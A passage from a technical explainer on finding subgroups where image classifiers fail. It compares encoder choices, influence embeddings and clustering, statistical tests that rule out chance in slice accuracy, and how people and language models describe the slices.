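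The silhouette score would not have helped to choose between them. It was lower for BiT on every collection, including the faces, where BiT was far better. Clusters can be compact and well separated without matching anything that matters. Sohoni and colleagues suggest labelling a small set of images by subgroup, if possible, and checking which clusters agree with the labels.

### Newer encoders

Outside encoders have since become common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), which introduced MCSD, uses CLIP for its main experiments and describes pretrained encoders as generally adopted in this field.

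A general-purpose encoder may separate images by features that have little to do with the model's failure. When Bissoto and colleagues clustered chest X-rays using an encoder trained on non-medical images and text, the clusters mostly reflected how the X-rays were taken. Frontal and side views rarely shared a cluster, and only three of the twelve other medical findings in the records were significantly associated with any cluster. An analyst looking for a failure on a particular disease might therefore find only differences between views, and would do better to cluster each view separately.

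Encoders such as CLIP produce vectors that mainly reflect the largest or most noticeable object in an image. To bring out the surroundings, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, subtract the average vector of the image's class from each vector before clustering. This has no effect on ordinary k-means within one class, because moving every point by the same amount leaves all distances unchanged, but it does affect cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

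The researchers tried the method on photographs of dogs, some with artificial snow, rain, blur or black bars added, and report that it could identify these disturbances. It clustered images of military vehicles by their surroundings, but the clusters' descriptions overlapped. Possible reasons include that the encoder's training data probably contained few military vehicles and that the vehicle images had less varied backgrounds.

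In the vehicle test, the same network served as both the encoder and the classifier under test. It labelled each image by comparing the image's vector with those of the class names, so the decision-boundary objection applies here too. As more classifiers are built on a few large pretrained networks, an analyst who wants a separate encoder has to check that the classifier doesn't use the same one.

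For satellite images, one current option is AlphaEarth, a model trained on about 3 billion images. It describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers per year, drawing on optical, radar and other data. On Moroccan farmland, El Moussaoui and colleagues found that one of these numbers had a rank correlation of about 0.72 with NDVI, another had a correlation of −0.72 with an index of plant moisture, and a third had a correlation of 0.71 with a radar signal that depends on the structure of the vegetation.

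The study didn't cluster the vectors or look for failures, but these properties could help explain why a classifier mistakes cropland for grassland. However, because each vector summarizes a whole year, images of the same field in May and October would have the same vector, so no cluster could reveal that the classifier fails on the field only after harvest. To find that failure, the analyst needs an encoder that works on the same single image as the classifier.

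Some methods combine the two kinds of features. According to *HiBug2* (2025), FACTS first makes the classifier rely more heavily on the cues it has learned, then clusters in CLIP's latent space. *CASPER* (2026) describes two other methods. LADDER converts the classifier's vectors into the latent space of a model trained on images and text, so that sentences can describe them. A method by Olesen and colleagues uses the classifier's own vectors but adds a layer that shortens them. Training this layer on the original labels keeps the information that matters for the prediction, which principal component analysis might discard.

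### Influence embeddings

InfEmbed, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses more of the tested classifier than its last layer. It groups test examples whose predictions depend on the training data in similar ways. The starting point is the influence function, which estimates, up to a constant factor, how much the loss on a test example z would rise if the classifier had trained without the example z′:

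I(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how fast that loss changes with each network parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive influence means that z′ helped the classifier with z, and a negative one means that it hurt.

The influences of all the training examples on z make up a list, and test examples with similar lists are the ones to group together. But each list is as long as the training set. Wang and colleagues therefore replace H⁻¹ with an approximation, Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, in which M has only D columns and λ is a diagonal matrix. They define the influence embedding of z as

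μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ g(z)

This is a vector of D numbers, usually 100 in their experiments. The approximate influence of z′ on z is now the dot product μ(z′)·μ(z).

Test examples with nearby embeddings have similar lists of influences. If two test examples have embeddings μ₁ and μ₂, the influences of a training example z′ on them differ by μ(z′)·(μ₁ − μ₂), which is at most ‖μ(z′)‖ × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ in size. Squaring this bound and summing over the training set shows that the squared distance between the two lists is at most a constant times ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². InfEmbed runs k-means on the embeddings.

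A simplified version shows what brings two examples together. If only the parameters of the last layer count, the dot product of their gradients is

(y₁ − p₁)·(y₂ − p₂) × (x₁·x₂)

where x is the last-layer feature vector, p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Take a dog to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "wolf", so that y − p is (0.8, −0.8). With another dog at 0.1 and 0.9, the first factor is 1.44. With a correctly labelled dog at 0.95 and 0.05, it is only 0.08, even if the feature vectors are identical.

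InfEmbed is therefore error-aware, and the decision-boundary objection applies to it too. In one trial, a classifier sorted 7,600 news texts into four topics and made 475 errors. Nine of InfEmbed's 25 slices had accuracies of at most 10%. The classifier got only 3% of the 452 texts in these nine slices right, so they held about 438 of the 475 errors. InfEmbed had mostly separated the errors from the correct predictions, so the slices' low accuracy is not evidence that the classifier fails on a particular kind of text.

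InfEmbed did well at finding planted weaknesses. On Domino's 1,235 trials, its average precision at 10 was higher than Domino's in eight of the nine categories:

| Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Photographs | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
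| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These results suggest that clustering a classifier's last-layer vectors misses useful information the classifier contains about its own failures. But the trials suit InfEmbed particularly well, because their designers created each weakness by altering the training data, and the influence function measures the effect of training data. On a version of the SpotCheck images, InfEmbed found 91% of the blindspots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 15%, about twice PlaneSpot's. Replacing k-means with either of two other clustering algorithms hardly changed the share of blindspots found (92% and 89%), so the embeddings mattered more than the algorithm.

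Wang and colleagues also define coherence differently from most researchers. They call a slice coherent if its errors have the same cause in the training data, whether or not its members share something a person can name. One slice of ImageNet photographs contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. To explain it, they looked at the slice's "opponents", the training images with the most harmful influence on it. Every opponent they displayed contained a clock hand, which is thin like a snake. Someone who looked only at the slice would probably have missed the connection.

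In another trial, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one of five age groups, then tested the classifier on unmarked images. InfEmbed found a low-accuracy slice made up of that age group, and about 80% of the slice's opponents, the training images that most increased its loss, carried the mark. An outside encoder can't provide this information. But InfEmbed needs the classifier's parameters and training data, whereas clustering with an outside encoder needs only the test images and the predicted labels.

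### Clustering in two spaces

Neither kind of feature is reliably better, so it is sensible to cluster each class twice, once with the classifier's own vectors and once with a separate encoder's, and compare the low-accuracy slices. The comparison needs care because both slices contain many errors. Suppose a class has 200 images, 36 of them misclassified. The low-accuracy slice from the classifier's own features has 30 images, 24 of them errors. The one from the separate encoder has 40 images, 22 of them errors. The two slices share 15 images.

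The first slice contains two thirds of all the errors in the class, which is enough to explain why it shares 15 images with the second slice, when two unrelated slices of these sizes would share about 6. Even if the first slice had collected errors without regard to what the images show, it would still include about 15 of the 22 errors in the second. Only a clearly larger overlap, such as 21 errors, would suggest that both networks represent the failing images as a group.

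| Where accuracy is low | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with a larger overlap than the errors alone explain | The classifier fails on images that resemble one another | Look at the shared images first |
| Only the classifier's own features | The decision boundary made the slice, or the classifier reacts to a cue that the encoder ignores | Try another encoder, and look for the cue in similar images that the classifier got right |
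| Only the separate encoder | The images look alike, but the classifier's vectors don't place them together | Keep the slice, since k-means formed it without using the classifier |

If a low-accuracy cluster appears only when the analyst uses the classifier's own features, the analyst can also remove the component of each vector that separates the true label from the usual wrong one, then cluster the images again. If the low-accuracy cluster disappears, its images were probably grouped because of their position relative to the decision boundary between those two labels. If most of its images stay together, they have something else in common.

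The separate encoder should have been trained on images like those in the test set and should take every band or channel that the classifier does. If several encoders qualify, the analyst can label one known subgroup by hand, such as X-rays with a chest drain, and choose the encoder whose clusters separate it best. An encoder that separates X-rays with drains may still miss a subgroup that nobody has thought of, so it is worth keeping the slices from the second-best encoder as well.

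## When is a low slice accuracy only chance?

A slice's accuracy is an estimate, because the test set contains only a sample of the images that could belong to the slice. If a classifier labels 2 of a slice's 20 images correctly, its accuracy there is 10%, but another 20 images of the same kind might have given 0% or 25%. A low accuracy is also weaker evidence of a real problem if an analyst looked through many slices to find it.

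### An interval for one slice

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the slice's true accuracy, meaning the classifier's accuracy on an endless supply of images that would fall in the slice. A good method for 95% intervals produces a range that contains the true value in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval comes close to this even when samples are small. If the classifier labels a share a of n images correctly, the interval runs from (c − h)/d to (c + h)/d, where

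- c = a + z²/(2n)
- h = z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))
- d = 1 + z²/n

and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

For 2 correct out of 20, the interval is 3% to 30%. For 20 out of 200, it is 7% to 15%, about a third as wide, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images. Even if the two cropland slices had only ten patches each, their intervals would be 2% to 40% and 72% to 100%, assuming the patches were independent.

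The more familiar formula, a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n), gives −3% to 23% for 2 out of 20. If the classifier got all 20 images wrong, the formula would give an interval of zero width, while Wilson's would run from 0% to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on simulated test results. Even with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They also found that intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, were too narrow. They recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which is nearly the same for 2 out of 20. They studied language models, but the arithmetic applies to any list of right and wrong answers.

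### The worst of many slices

Now suppose that k-means divides a class into ten slices of 20 images, and that the classifier's true accuracy is 80% in every one. The chance that a particular slice scores 60% or less is 3.2%. The chance that at least one of the ten does is

1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰ ≈ 0.28

so more than one analyst in four would find such a slice when there was nothing to find. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 20 is 39% to 78%, which excludes 80%, so the interval alone would not prevent the mistake.

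In this example, the lowest-scoring slice scores about 66% on average, 14 points below its true accuracy. A slice can score lowest because the classifier does worse on that kind of image or because the sample happened to include more errors than usual, and picking the lowest score makes both more likely. If the analyst collected 20 new images for the same slice, its expected score would be 80%. With 200 images per slice, the lowest of the ten scores would still be about 4 points too low on average.

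Slices that really do differ have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that several common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst, come out too large on average. For the variance between groups, they give the exact size of the excess:

expected variance of observed accuracies = variance of true accuracies + average sampling variance

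For a slice of 20 images with a true accuracy of 80%, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/20, or 0.008. Ten such slices would have observed accuracies with a standard deviation of about 9 points. To estimate the variance of the slices' true accuracies, an analyst can subtract the average of a(1 − a)/n from the observed variance, where a is a slice's accuracy and n is its number of images.

An ordinary bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because resampling adds more random variation. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with the same true accuracy. None of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the correct value, zero. After they corrected for the variation from both the original sampling and the resampling, 99.7% of the intervals did.

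Increasing k makes the worst slice less trustworthy, because there are more slices and each one is smaller. GEORGE filters its extra clusters because too many make estimates of worst-group accuracy "overly pessimistic and unstable". Sohoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which they retrained networks to do better on the worst cluster of handwritten digits. Worst-group accuracy rose from 95.0% with two clusters per class to 96.3% with five, then fell to 90.8% with 100. This shows that fragmented clusters are poor training groups, but it doesn't directly measure the error in the estimates. To get steadier estimates for the rare eights, the study kept all their test images and gave them less weight, since thinning them out to match the training set would have left only 50 to 60.

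### Did the clustering use the errors?

Plain k-means on a separate encoder's vectors forms slices without using the classifier's errors. If those errors fell at random, each slice would contain a random sample of them. The accuracy of any one slice is therefore a fair estimate, and the main problem is the number of comparisons. The analyst can measure accuracy on the same images and correct for that number, as long as it includes every slice from every k and every encoder tried. Reporting only the clustering with the most striking slice would make the choice of clustering depend on the errors.

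With error-aware clustering, correcting for the number of slices is not enough to rule out chance. In a class of 400 images with 80 errors scattered at random, a method that gives errors enough weight could put all 80 in one slice. The analyst has to measure the slice's accuracy on new images, where in this example it would be about 80%.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino and other methods by fitting the slices on one set of images and applying them to another. To estimate a slice's accuracy, the analyst must also assign the new images to slices by their feature vectors alone. In Domino's mixture model, this means leaving out the terms for the true and predicted labels. Otherwise the new errors would collect in the same slice and its accuracy would be low again.

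K-means on the tested classifier's own vectors may group images because they lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. New images on that side will join the same slice, so its accuracy will be low on new data too. This doesn't show that the images have anything else in common.

### Measuring slices on new images

The following procedure works for both plain and error-aware clustering:

1. Divide the class's test images at random into two halves, keeping all the images of one patient or scene together.
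2. Choose the settings and fit the cluster centres on the first half.
3. Assign each image in the second half to the nearest centre, using only its feature vector.
4. Calculate each slice's accuracy and Wilson interval from the second half.
5. Correct for the number of slices compared.
6. Repeat with other random seeds and other values of k.

An analyst who picks a single suspicious slice from the first half makes only one comparison in the second half, so that run needs no correction for multiple comparisons. With a separate encoder, the analyst can also fit plain k-means on the training images and keep the whole test set for measuring accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues similarly fitted clusters on training images and assigned validation images to them.

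Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a gap can shrink on new data. They examined a language model's errors on 115 questions about documents, using 34 candidate properties of the questions. In the first part of the data, questions with many named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. On the remaining questions, the difference was 5 points. They note that the smaller difference is consistent with selection having exaggerated the original gap but doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

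Splitting the data also makes real gaps harder to confirm. In their simulations with 75 to 80 examples in each half, a real gap of 10 points passed both stages less than 4% of the time. A gap had to be 36 or 37 points to pass about 80% of the time. These figures are for groups that contain half the examples, and a typical slice is smaller. A slice that fails the second stage may still be a real weakness, and the analyst may need to collect more images of that kind.

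### A permutation test

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce an accuracy as low as the one observed. Its null hypothesis is that the classifier's errors have nothing to do with the slices, so that any distribution of the same number of errors among the images was equally likely. The analyst keeps the slices fixed and shuffles the marks "right" and "wrong" among all the images of the class. After each shuffle, a program records the lowest slice accuracy. If B shuffles produce r results at least as low as the real one, then

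p = (r + 1)/(B + 1)

This p-value allows for the number of slices because it compares the worst slice with the worst slice from each shuffle. In a class of 200 images with 40 errors and ten slices of 20, nearly a quarter of the shuffles would produce a slice with an accuracy of 60% or less. This is slightly below the earlier 28% because shuffling fixes the total at 40 errors. If the slices differ in size, the smallest ones will tend to have the lowest accuracies by chance, so the program should record the lowest single-slice p-value after each shuffle instead of the lowest accuracy.

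For a single slice, no shuffling is necessary. If a class has N images and E errors, the chance that a random group of m images contains exactly x errors is

C(E, x) × C(N − E, m − x) / C(N, m)

where C(E, x) is the number of ways to choose x things from E. Adding this up over every x at least as large as the observed number of errors gives the p-value. The table applies it to the three worst slices in a class of this kind.

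| Slice | Correct | p-value | p-value × 10 | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 0.0014 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| B | 11 of 20 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| C | 12 of 20 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of slices and flags a slice if the result is below 0.05. Here it flags only slice A. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to limit the average share of false alarms among the slices it flags. It sorts the p-values, compares the r-th smallest with 0.05 × r/10, and flags every slice up to the last one within its limit. Here it flags A and B. Confidence intervals also need adjusting for the number of slices. With ten slices, z rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the interval for slice C widens to between 31% and 83%, which includes the class accuracy of 80%.

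Rejecting the permutation test's null hypothesis shows that the errors are not distributed at random among the slices. It doesn't show that a slice matches a subgroup, that its true gap is as large as the observed one, or why the classifier fails there. For example, if accuracy declines gradually along a continuous range of images, cutting the range in half can give a very small p-value even if neither half is a distinct subgroup.

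For this reason, *GH-ESD* (2025), which proposes hypotheses about a model's failures, also requires that errors become more common as images match a hypothesis more closely. An analyst could similarly compare the error rates of images near the centre of a slice and near its edge.

### Slice Finder and tests for many groups

Slice Finder, a tool that Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe, searches tables of data for groups such as "education = Doctorate". For each group, it tests whether the model's average loss is higher there than on all the other examples. A group must pass a significance test and also have a large enough effect size:

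effect size = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss elsewhere) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual losses in the two sets. The effect size matters because a large test set can make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

Slice Finder uses alpha-investing because the number of groups it will test isn't known beforehand. The procedure starts with an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses up some of it, and each discovery restores some. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected total number of discoveries. A single k-means run produces a known number of slices, so the simpler corrections are enough. Alpha-investing is more useful to someone who keeps trying new encoders and values of k with no fixed stopping point.

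Chung and colleagues also tried k-means as a baseline and found that its groups had an average effect size near zero. But they clustered rows of census and credit-card data by their recorded features, so the result is weak evidence about clustering images within one class by their feature vectors.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, test whether a group's result is worse than average by more than a chosen margin. In one example, they examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age in data on a tool that predicts reoffending. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. Another of their methods calculates bounds that hold for all groups at once, so an analyst could state with 95% confidence that no slice has an accuracy below a certain figure.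 The guarantees are for large samples, and the bounds are loose for small groups.

### Are the clusters themselves distinct?

In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) test whether two clusters have different average feature vectors, which doesn't involve the classifier's accuracy. An ordinary test doesn't work here because k-means forms clusters by separating points that differ. When they ran k-means on 100 points from a single round cloud, ordinary tests found significant differences between the clusters far too often.

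Splitting the data doesn't help here. Each new point is assigned to a cluster by its features, so the clusters will differ in those features again. Splitting does work for slice accuracy when the encoder is separate from the classifier, because the classifier's errors then don't affect which slice an image joins.

Chen and Witten solve this by comparing the observed difference only with differences that would have led k-means to the same clusters at every step. In one of their examples, the distance between two cluster means was 4.37, and k-means would have found the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. The test therefore measures how unusual 4.37 is among distances above 3.59. It assumes that the points are independent and that their noise is normally distributed with a known size, which may not be true of real feature vectors. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after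 K-means clustering* (2024) extends the approach to several pairs.

Two clusters can have equal accuracies even if they pass this test. Their accuracies can also differ when they fail it, because a classifier may do worse at one end of a single cloud of points. The permutation test is more relevant for an analyst looking for errors.

### Do the same slices come back?

To compare k-means runs from different starts, an analyst can use the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two divisions of the same images agree. Let P be the number of pairs of images that share a slice in one division, Q the number in the other, and S the number that share a slice in both. Then

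index = (S − R) / ((P + Q)/2 − R)

where R is P × Q divided by the total number of pairs, the value of S expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

The eight dog photographs form 28 pairs. Clustering by distance gave two slices of four, so P is 12. Clustering by angle gave slices of one and seven, so Q is 21. Nine pairs share a slice in both divisions, and R is also 9, so the index is 0. If the second division had differed from the first only by moving photograph D to the other slice, the index would have been 0.49. To compare runs that used different halves of the data, the analyst can first assign all the images to each set of centres.

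The index describes the whole division, so it can fall even when the failing slice stays the same. It also falls when a larger k only splits a slice in two. The analyst should therefore also record the share of the failing slice's images that land in low-accuracy slices in each run.

K-means will cut a long, continuous cloud of points in the same place almost every time, so a stable split alone isn't evidence of a subgroup. Repeating the split also adds no new evidence about accuracy, because every run reuses the same errors. Repantis and colleagues point out that repeated splits show how sensitive a result is but don't independently confirm it.

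### Several images of one patient or scene

All the calculations so far treat the images as independent. Ten X-rays of one patient are not, because whatever makes one of them difficult for the classifier probably affects the others. If each patient has m images, the effective number of images is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on two images of the same patient. For 200 X-rays from 20 patients and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 36. If the classifier gets 10% of them right, the Wilson interval is then about 4% to 24%, instead of 7% to 15%.

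Resampling by patient avoids having to estimate ρ. A program lists the patients with images in the slice and draws the same number of patients from that list at random, with replacement. Each time it draws a patient, it includes all of that patient's images from the slice. It calculates the accuracy on the included images, repeats the whole draw several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.

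This method needs a reasonable number of patients. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which several questions concern the same passage of text. A standard correction for the grouping gave unreliable intervals when data were few. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each passage gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

Satellite patches can be even less independent. *SEN12MS* (2019) reports that its neighbouring patches overlap by 50%, so the same field can appear in several of them. The contest patches used for the cropland result don't overlap, but they come from only seven scenes. Suppose three whole scenes fell in the failing slice and four in the other. A permutation test would then have to move whole scenes between the slices. There are only 35 ways to choose three scenes from seven, so the p-value could not be lower than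 1/35, or about 0.03, however many patches each scene contained. Correcting for even two comparisons would raise that minimum above 0.05.

If some scenes have patches in both slices, the analyst can instead shuffle the marks separately within each scene. This tests whether the slices differ in accuracy among patches from the same place. Neighbouring patches may still share a field or a labelling error, so shuffling blocks of adjacent patches is safer than shuffling single patches.

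## Can people tell what the examples in a slice have in common?

A slice is only a list of images, even if it passes every statistical check. Someone has to identify what the images have in common before developers can collect more training images of that kind or avoid using the classifier where it fails. For example, an analyst who sees snow and bare soil throughout a failing slice of cropland might conclude that the model fails on cropland in winter.

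That conclusion covers every winter image of cropland, including images that k-means put in other slices and images not yet taken. Suppose a test set has 200 patches of cropland in winter. The failing slice holds 40 of them, and the classifier gets 10% of those right and 90% of the other 160. Its accuracy on winter cropland is then (4 + 144)/200, or 74%. If the class accuracy is 80%, the performance gap is 6 points for winter cropland and 70 points for the slice. All 40 patches do show winter, but the classifier's low accuracy on them must come from something narrower, which the analyst's description doesn't capture.

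### Failures from a subgroup that does well

The mismatch can be worse when an algorithm uses the classifier's errors to choose the images. Suppose a class has 1,000 photographs of dogs, 150 of them taken on a beach. The classifier labels 90% of the beach photographs correctly, which is better than its average. The algorithm returns a slice of 20 images, containing the 15 beach photographs that the classifier got wrong, one beach photograph that it got right, and four misclassified photographs taken elsewhere.

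| Photographs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slice (20) | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| All dogs on a beach (150) | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| All other dogs (850) | 665 | 185 | 78% |
| Whole class (1,000) | 800 | 200 | 80% |

Sixteen of the 20 images in the slice show a beach, and nearly all of them are errors. Most people would write "the classifier fails on dogs on beaches", which is false. The earlier example of zebras photographed with people had the same problem. Here people would also be turning the slice's low accuracy into a general claim, and a developer might spend money acting on it.

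Plain k-means on vectors from a separate encoder is less prone to this problem, but the problem returns if an analyst looks only at the misclassified images in a k-means slice.

### How often people get it right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people who look at slices reach correct conclusions. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs from COCO and planted no weaknesses in it. They randomly chose five kinds of object from those that the network detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they used four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot (both error-aware methods described earlier) and, as a baseline, four random samples of the network's mistakes, for 60 slices in total.

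The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each looked at 12 slices, and three people saw each slice, giving 180 descriptions. Participants first saw 40 random images of the object. For each slice they then saw 20 images, with a red border around those the network got wrong. They didn't know which method had produced the slice. They wrote one description of a group on which the network did badly, marked the images that fitted it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

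The researchers then tested the descriptions on a wider sample from the test set. For each description, CLIP ranked the images of the object by how closely they matched it, and the researchers looked through the top 80 for up to 40 that fit. They found at least 15 such images for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the other 44. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object.

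By this standard, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. The rate was 35% for random mistakes, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Domino's lead over the random mistakes was statistically significant, and its lead over PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). PlaneSpot's lead over the random mistakes could easily be due to chance. In the earlier tests with known blindspots, PlaneSpot recovered more of them than Domino did, so a method that is better at finding weak subgroups may not be better at helping people describe them.

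The percentages depend a good deal on how the researchers searched for matching images. CLIP tends to return clear, typical pictures. The network detected the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs, so the main analysis compared one set of images selected by CLIP with another. Johnson and colleagues also tried two alternatives. In the second, they searched for images that matched the description better than the plain name of the object.

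| Images that fit the description | Compared with | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP search | 100 typical images | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Ordinary CLIP search | Whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Contrastive CLIP search | Whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino ranked first and the random mistakes ranked last every time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single figure. The test may also have favoured Domino somewhat, because Domino's slices came from CLIP's feature vectors and CLIP was also used to find the images for testing the descriptions.

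### A good fit is not evidence

Many researchers had judged slices by their coherence, assuming that if most of a slice's images fit one description, the model must do badly on everything that fits it. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption by counting, for each Domino or PlaneSpot slice, how many of the 20 images the participant had marked as fitting the description. The count had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two methods. These figures come from fewer than 90 descriptions, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed, but a strong one is unlikely.

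In the beach example, this can happen because the share of a slice's images that show a beach gives no information about the beach photographs outside the slice, and whether the claim is true depends on those photographs.

People also find patterns in images that no algorithm has grouped. In the random samples of mistakes, participants wrote descriptions that fitted 8.8 of the 20 images on average. For Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the averages were 12.9 and 12.8, and participants found these slices easier to describe. So PlaneSpot's slices seemed as clear to them as Domino's, although fewer of their descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were correct.

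The three people who saw the same slice seldom all agreed on what it showed. They gave equivalent descriptions for 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and three different ones for 30%. For one slice, all three wrote that the network did badly on broccoli on pizza. The 25% is, if anything, too high, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators judged them so. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs that counted.

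People who describe a slice differently can both be right. "Giraffes with zebras" and "giraffes far from the camera" could both be groups on which the network does badly, and the same photographs could belong to both. In a pilot study, participants often combined two groups in one answer, as in silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. Some slices probably contain two subgroups, since clustering methods often merge them. Participants in the main study couldn't give such answers because they were told to name a single group.

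The study has other limits. The participants knew machine learning but weren't specialists in the subject of the images, as a radiologist looking at X-rays would be. Seeing what a set of missed fractures has in common takes training, unlike recognising a giraffe, so the results might be better or worse in medicine. Participants saw only the top 20 images of each slice, and several wanted to see more. One asked to retrieve other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". The study also didn't include plain k-means.

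### Descriptions written by machine

Domino can also describe its slices without a person. CLIP turns phrases as well as images into vectors, and it places a phrase near the images that it describes. Eyuboglu and colleagues prepared a list of thousands of phrases and gave each one the score

score = t · (s − c)

where t is the phrase's vector, s is the average vector of the images in the slice, and c is the average vector of the slice's most common class. Domino returns the phrase with the highest score.

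The subtraction keeps the class name from always scoring highest. Suppose "dog" is at (1, 0) and "snow" is at (0, 1). The average dog photograph is at (9, 1) and the average of the slice is at (9, 4). Without the subtraction, "dog" scores 9 and "snow" scores 4. Subtracting the dog average from the slice average leaves (0, 3), so "dog" scores 0 and "snow" scores 3.

In tests on photographs with known weak subgroups, the method ranked the subgroup's name or a synonym first for 35% of rare subgroups, 41% of correlation subgroups and 39% of noisy-label subgroups, and in the top ten for 57%, 55% and 49%. This is impressive given that the method chooses from a list of thousands of phrases, but an analyst who trusted the first phrase would usually be misled and wouldn't know when. The method also can't produce a description that isn't on the list.

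Other researchers found that some of Domino's phrases didn't fit the images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that the description of one slice of bird photographs mentioned "coast guards", who appear in none of them. On a collection of faces, the descriptions left out race, the attribute that mattered. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) set aside nonsensical descriptions before measuring failure rates. It also dropped three more, including "a photo of primate and broom", because it found no related images in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. Both papers compare Domino with their own methods, but anyone can check whether the bird photographs show coast guards.

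Newer methods use language models that accept images as well as text. *HiBug2*, from 2025, reverses the usual order by describing the images before looking for slices. GPT first lists attributes, such as the colour of an object or the clutter behind it, and possible values for each. It then labels every image with a value for every attribute. Finally, a program checks the combinations of up to three values that cover at least ten images, and reports any on which the tested model's accuracy is more than 20 points below its overall accuracy.

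This makes the slice identical to the subgroup, at least within the test set. The slice "white teddy bears that aren't holding anything" contains every image with those labels, including the ones the classifier got right. A ResNet-18 tended to mistake these bears for polar bears.

The drawback is that the method reports so many slices. On five kinds of bear, it reported 1,086 for the ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for another pretrained model. Many of these overlap, because one group of difficult images can fit dozens of combinations. Others are probably due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy will be more than 20 points lower on about one in 20 random groups of ten images.

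GPT also makes labelling errors. *HiBug2* argues that a few wrong labels hardly change a slice's average accuracy, which is true if the errors are random, but they may not be. A blurred photograph is hard for both GPT and the classifier under test, so if GPT tends to label blurred bears "not holding anything", that slice will have low accuracy because of the blur.

In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads sentences and suggests attributes that the classifier may depend on. The program then tests each suggestion, so one that fails does little harm. For an attribute such as a chest drain, the program would select the images of the class that lack it and check whether the error rate on them is much higher than on the whole class.

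Researchers often test only whether a description fits the examples it came from. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters the failures of language models and has a language model summarise each cluster. Its plan for human evaluation is to show annotators several failures with the summary and ask whether the summary is faithful to them and specific enough to be useful. This check would catch the coast guards example but miss "dogs on beaches", which is faithful to the slice but false as a claim about the classifier.

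### Whose words are they?

Konforti and colleagues object that these descriptions come from an auxiliary model with no connection to how the tested model makes its decisions, so they may miss the real source of the error or carry over the auxiliary model's own biases. Their method, CB-SLICE, describes a slice with the named concepts that the tested network itself predicts. For each concept, CB-SLICE sets the network's prediction to "present" and to "absent" and calculates how much an image's probability of belonging to the slice changes between the two. The concepts with the largest average change across the slice become its keywords.

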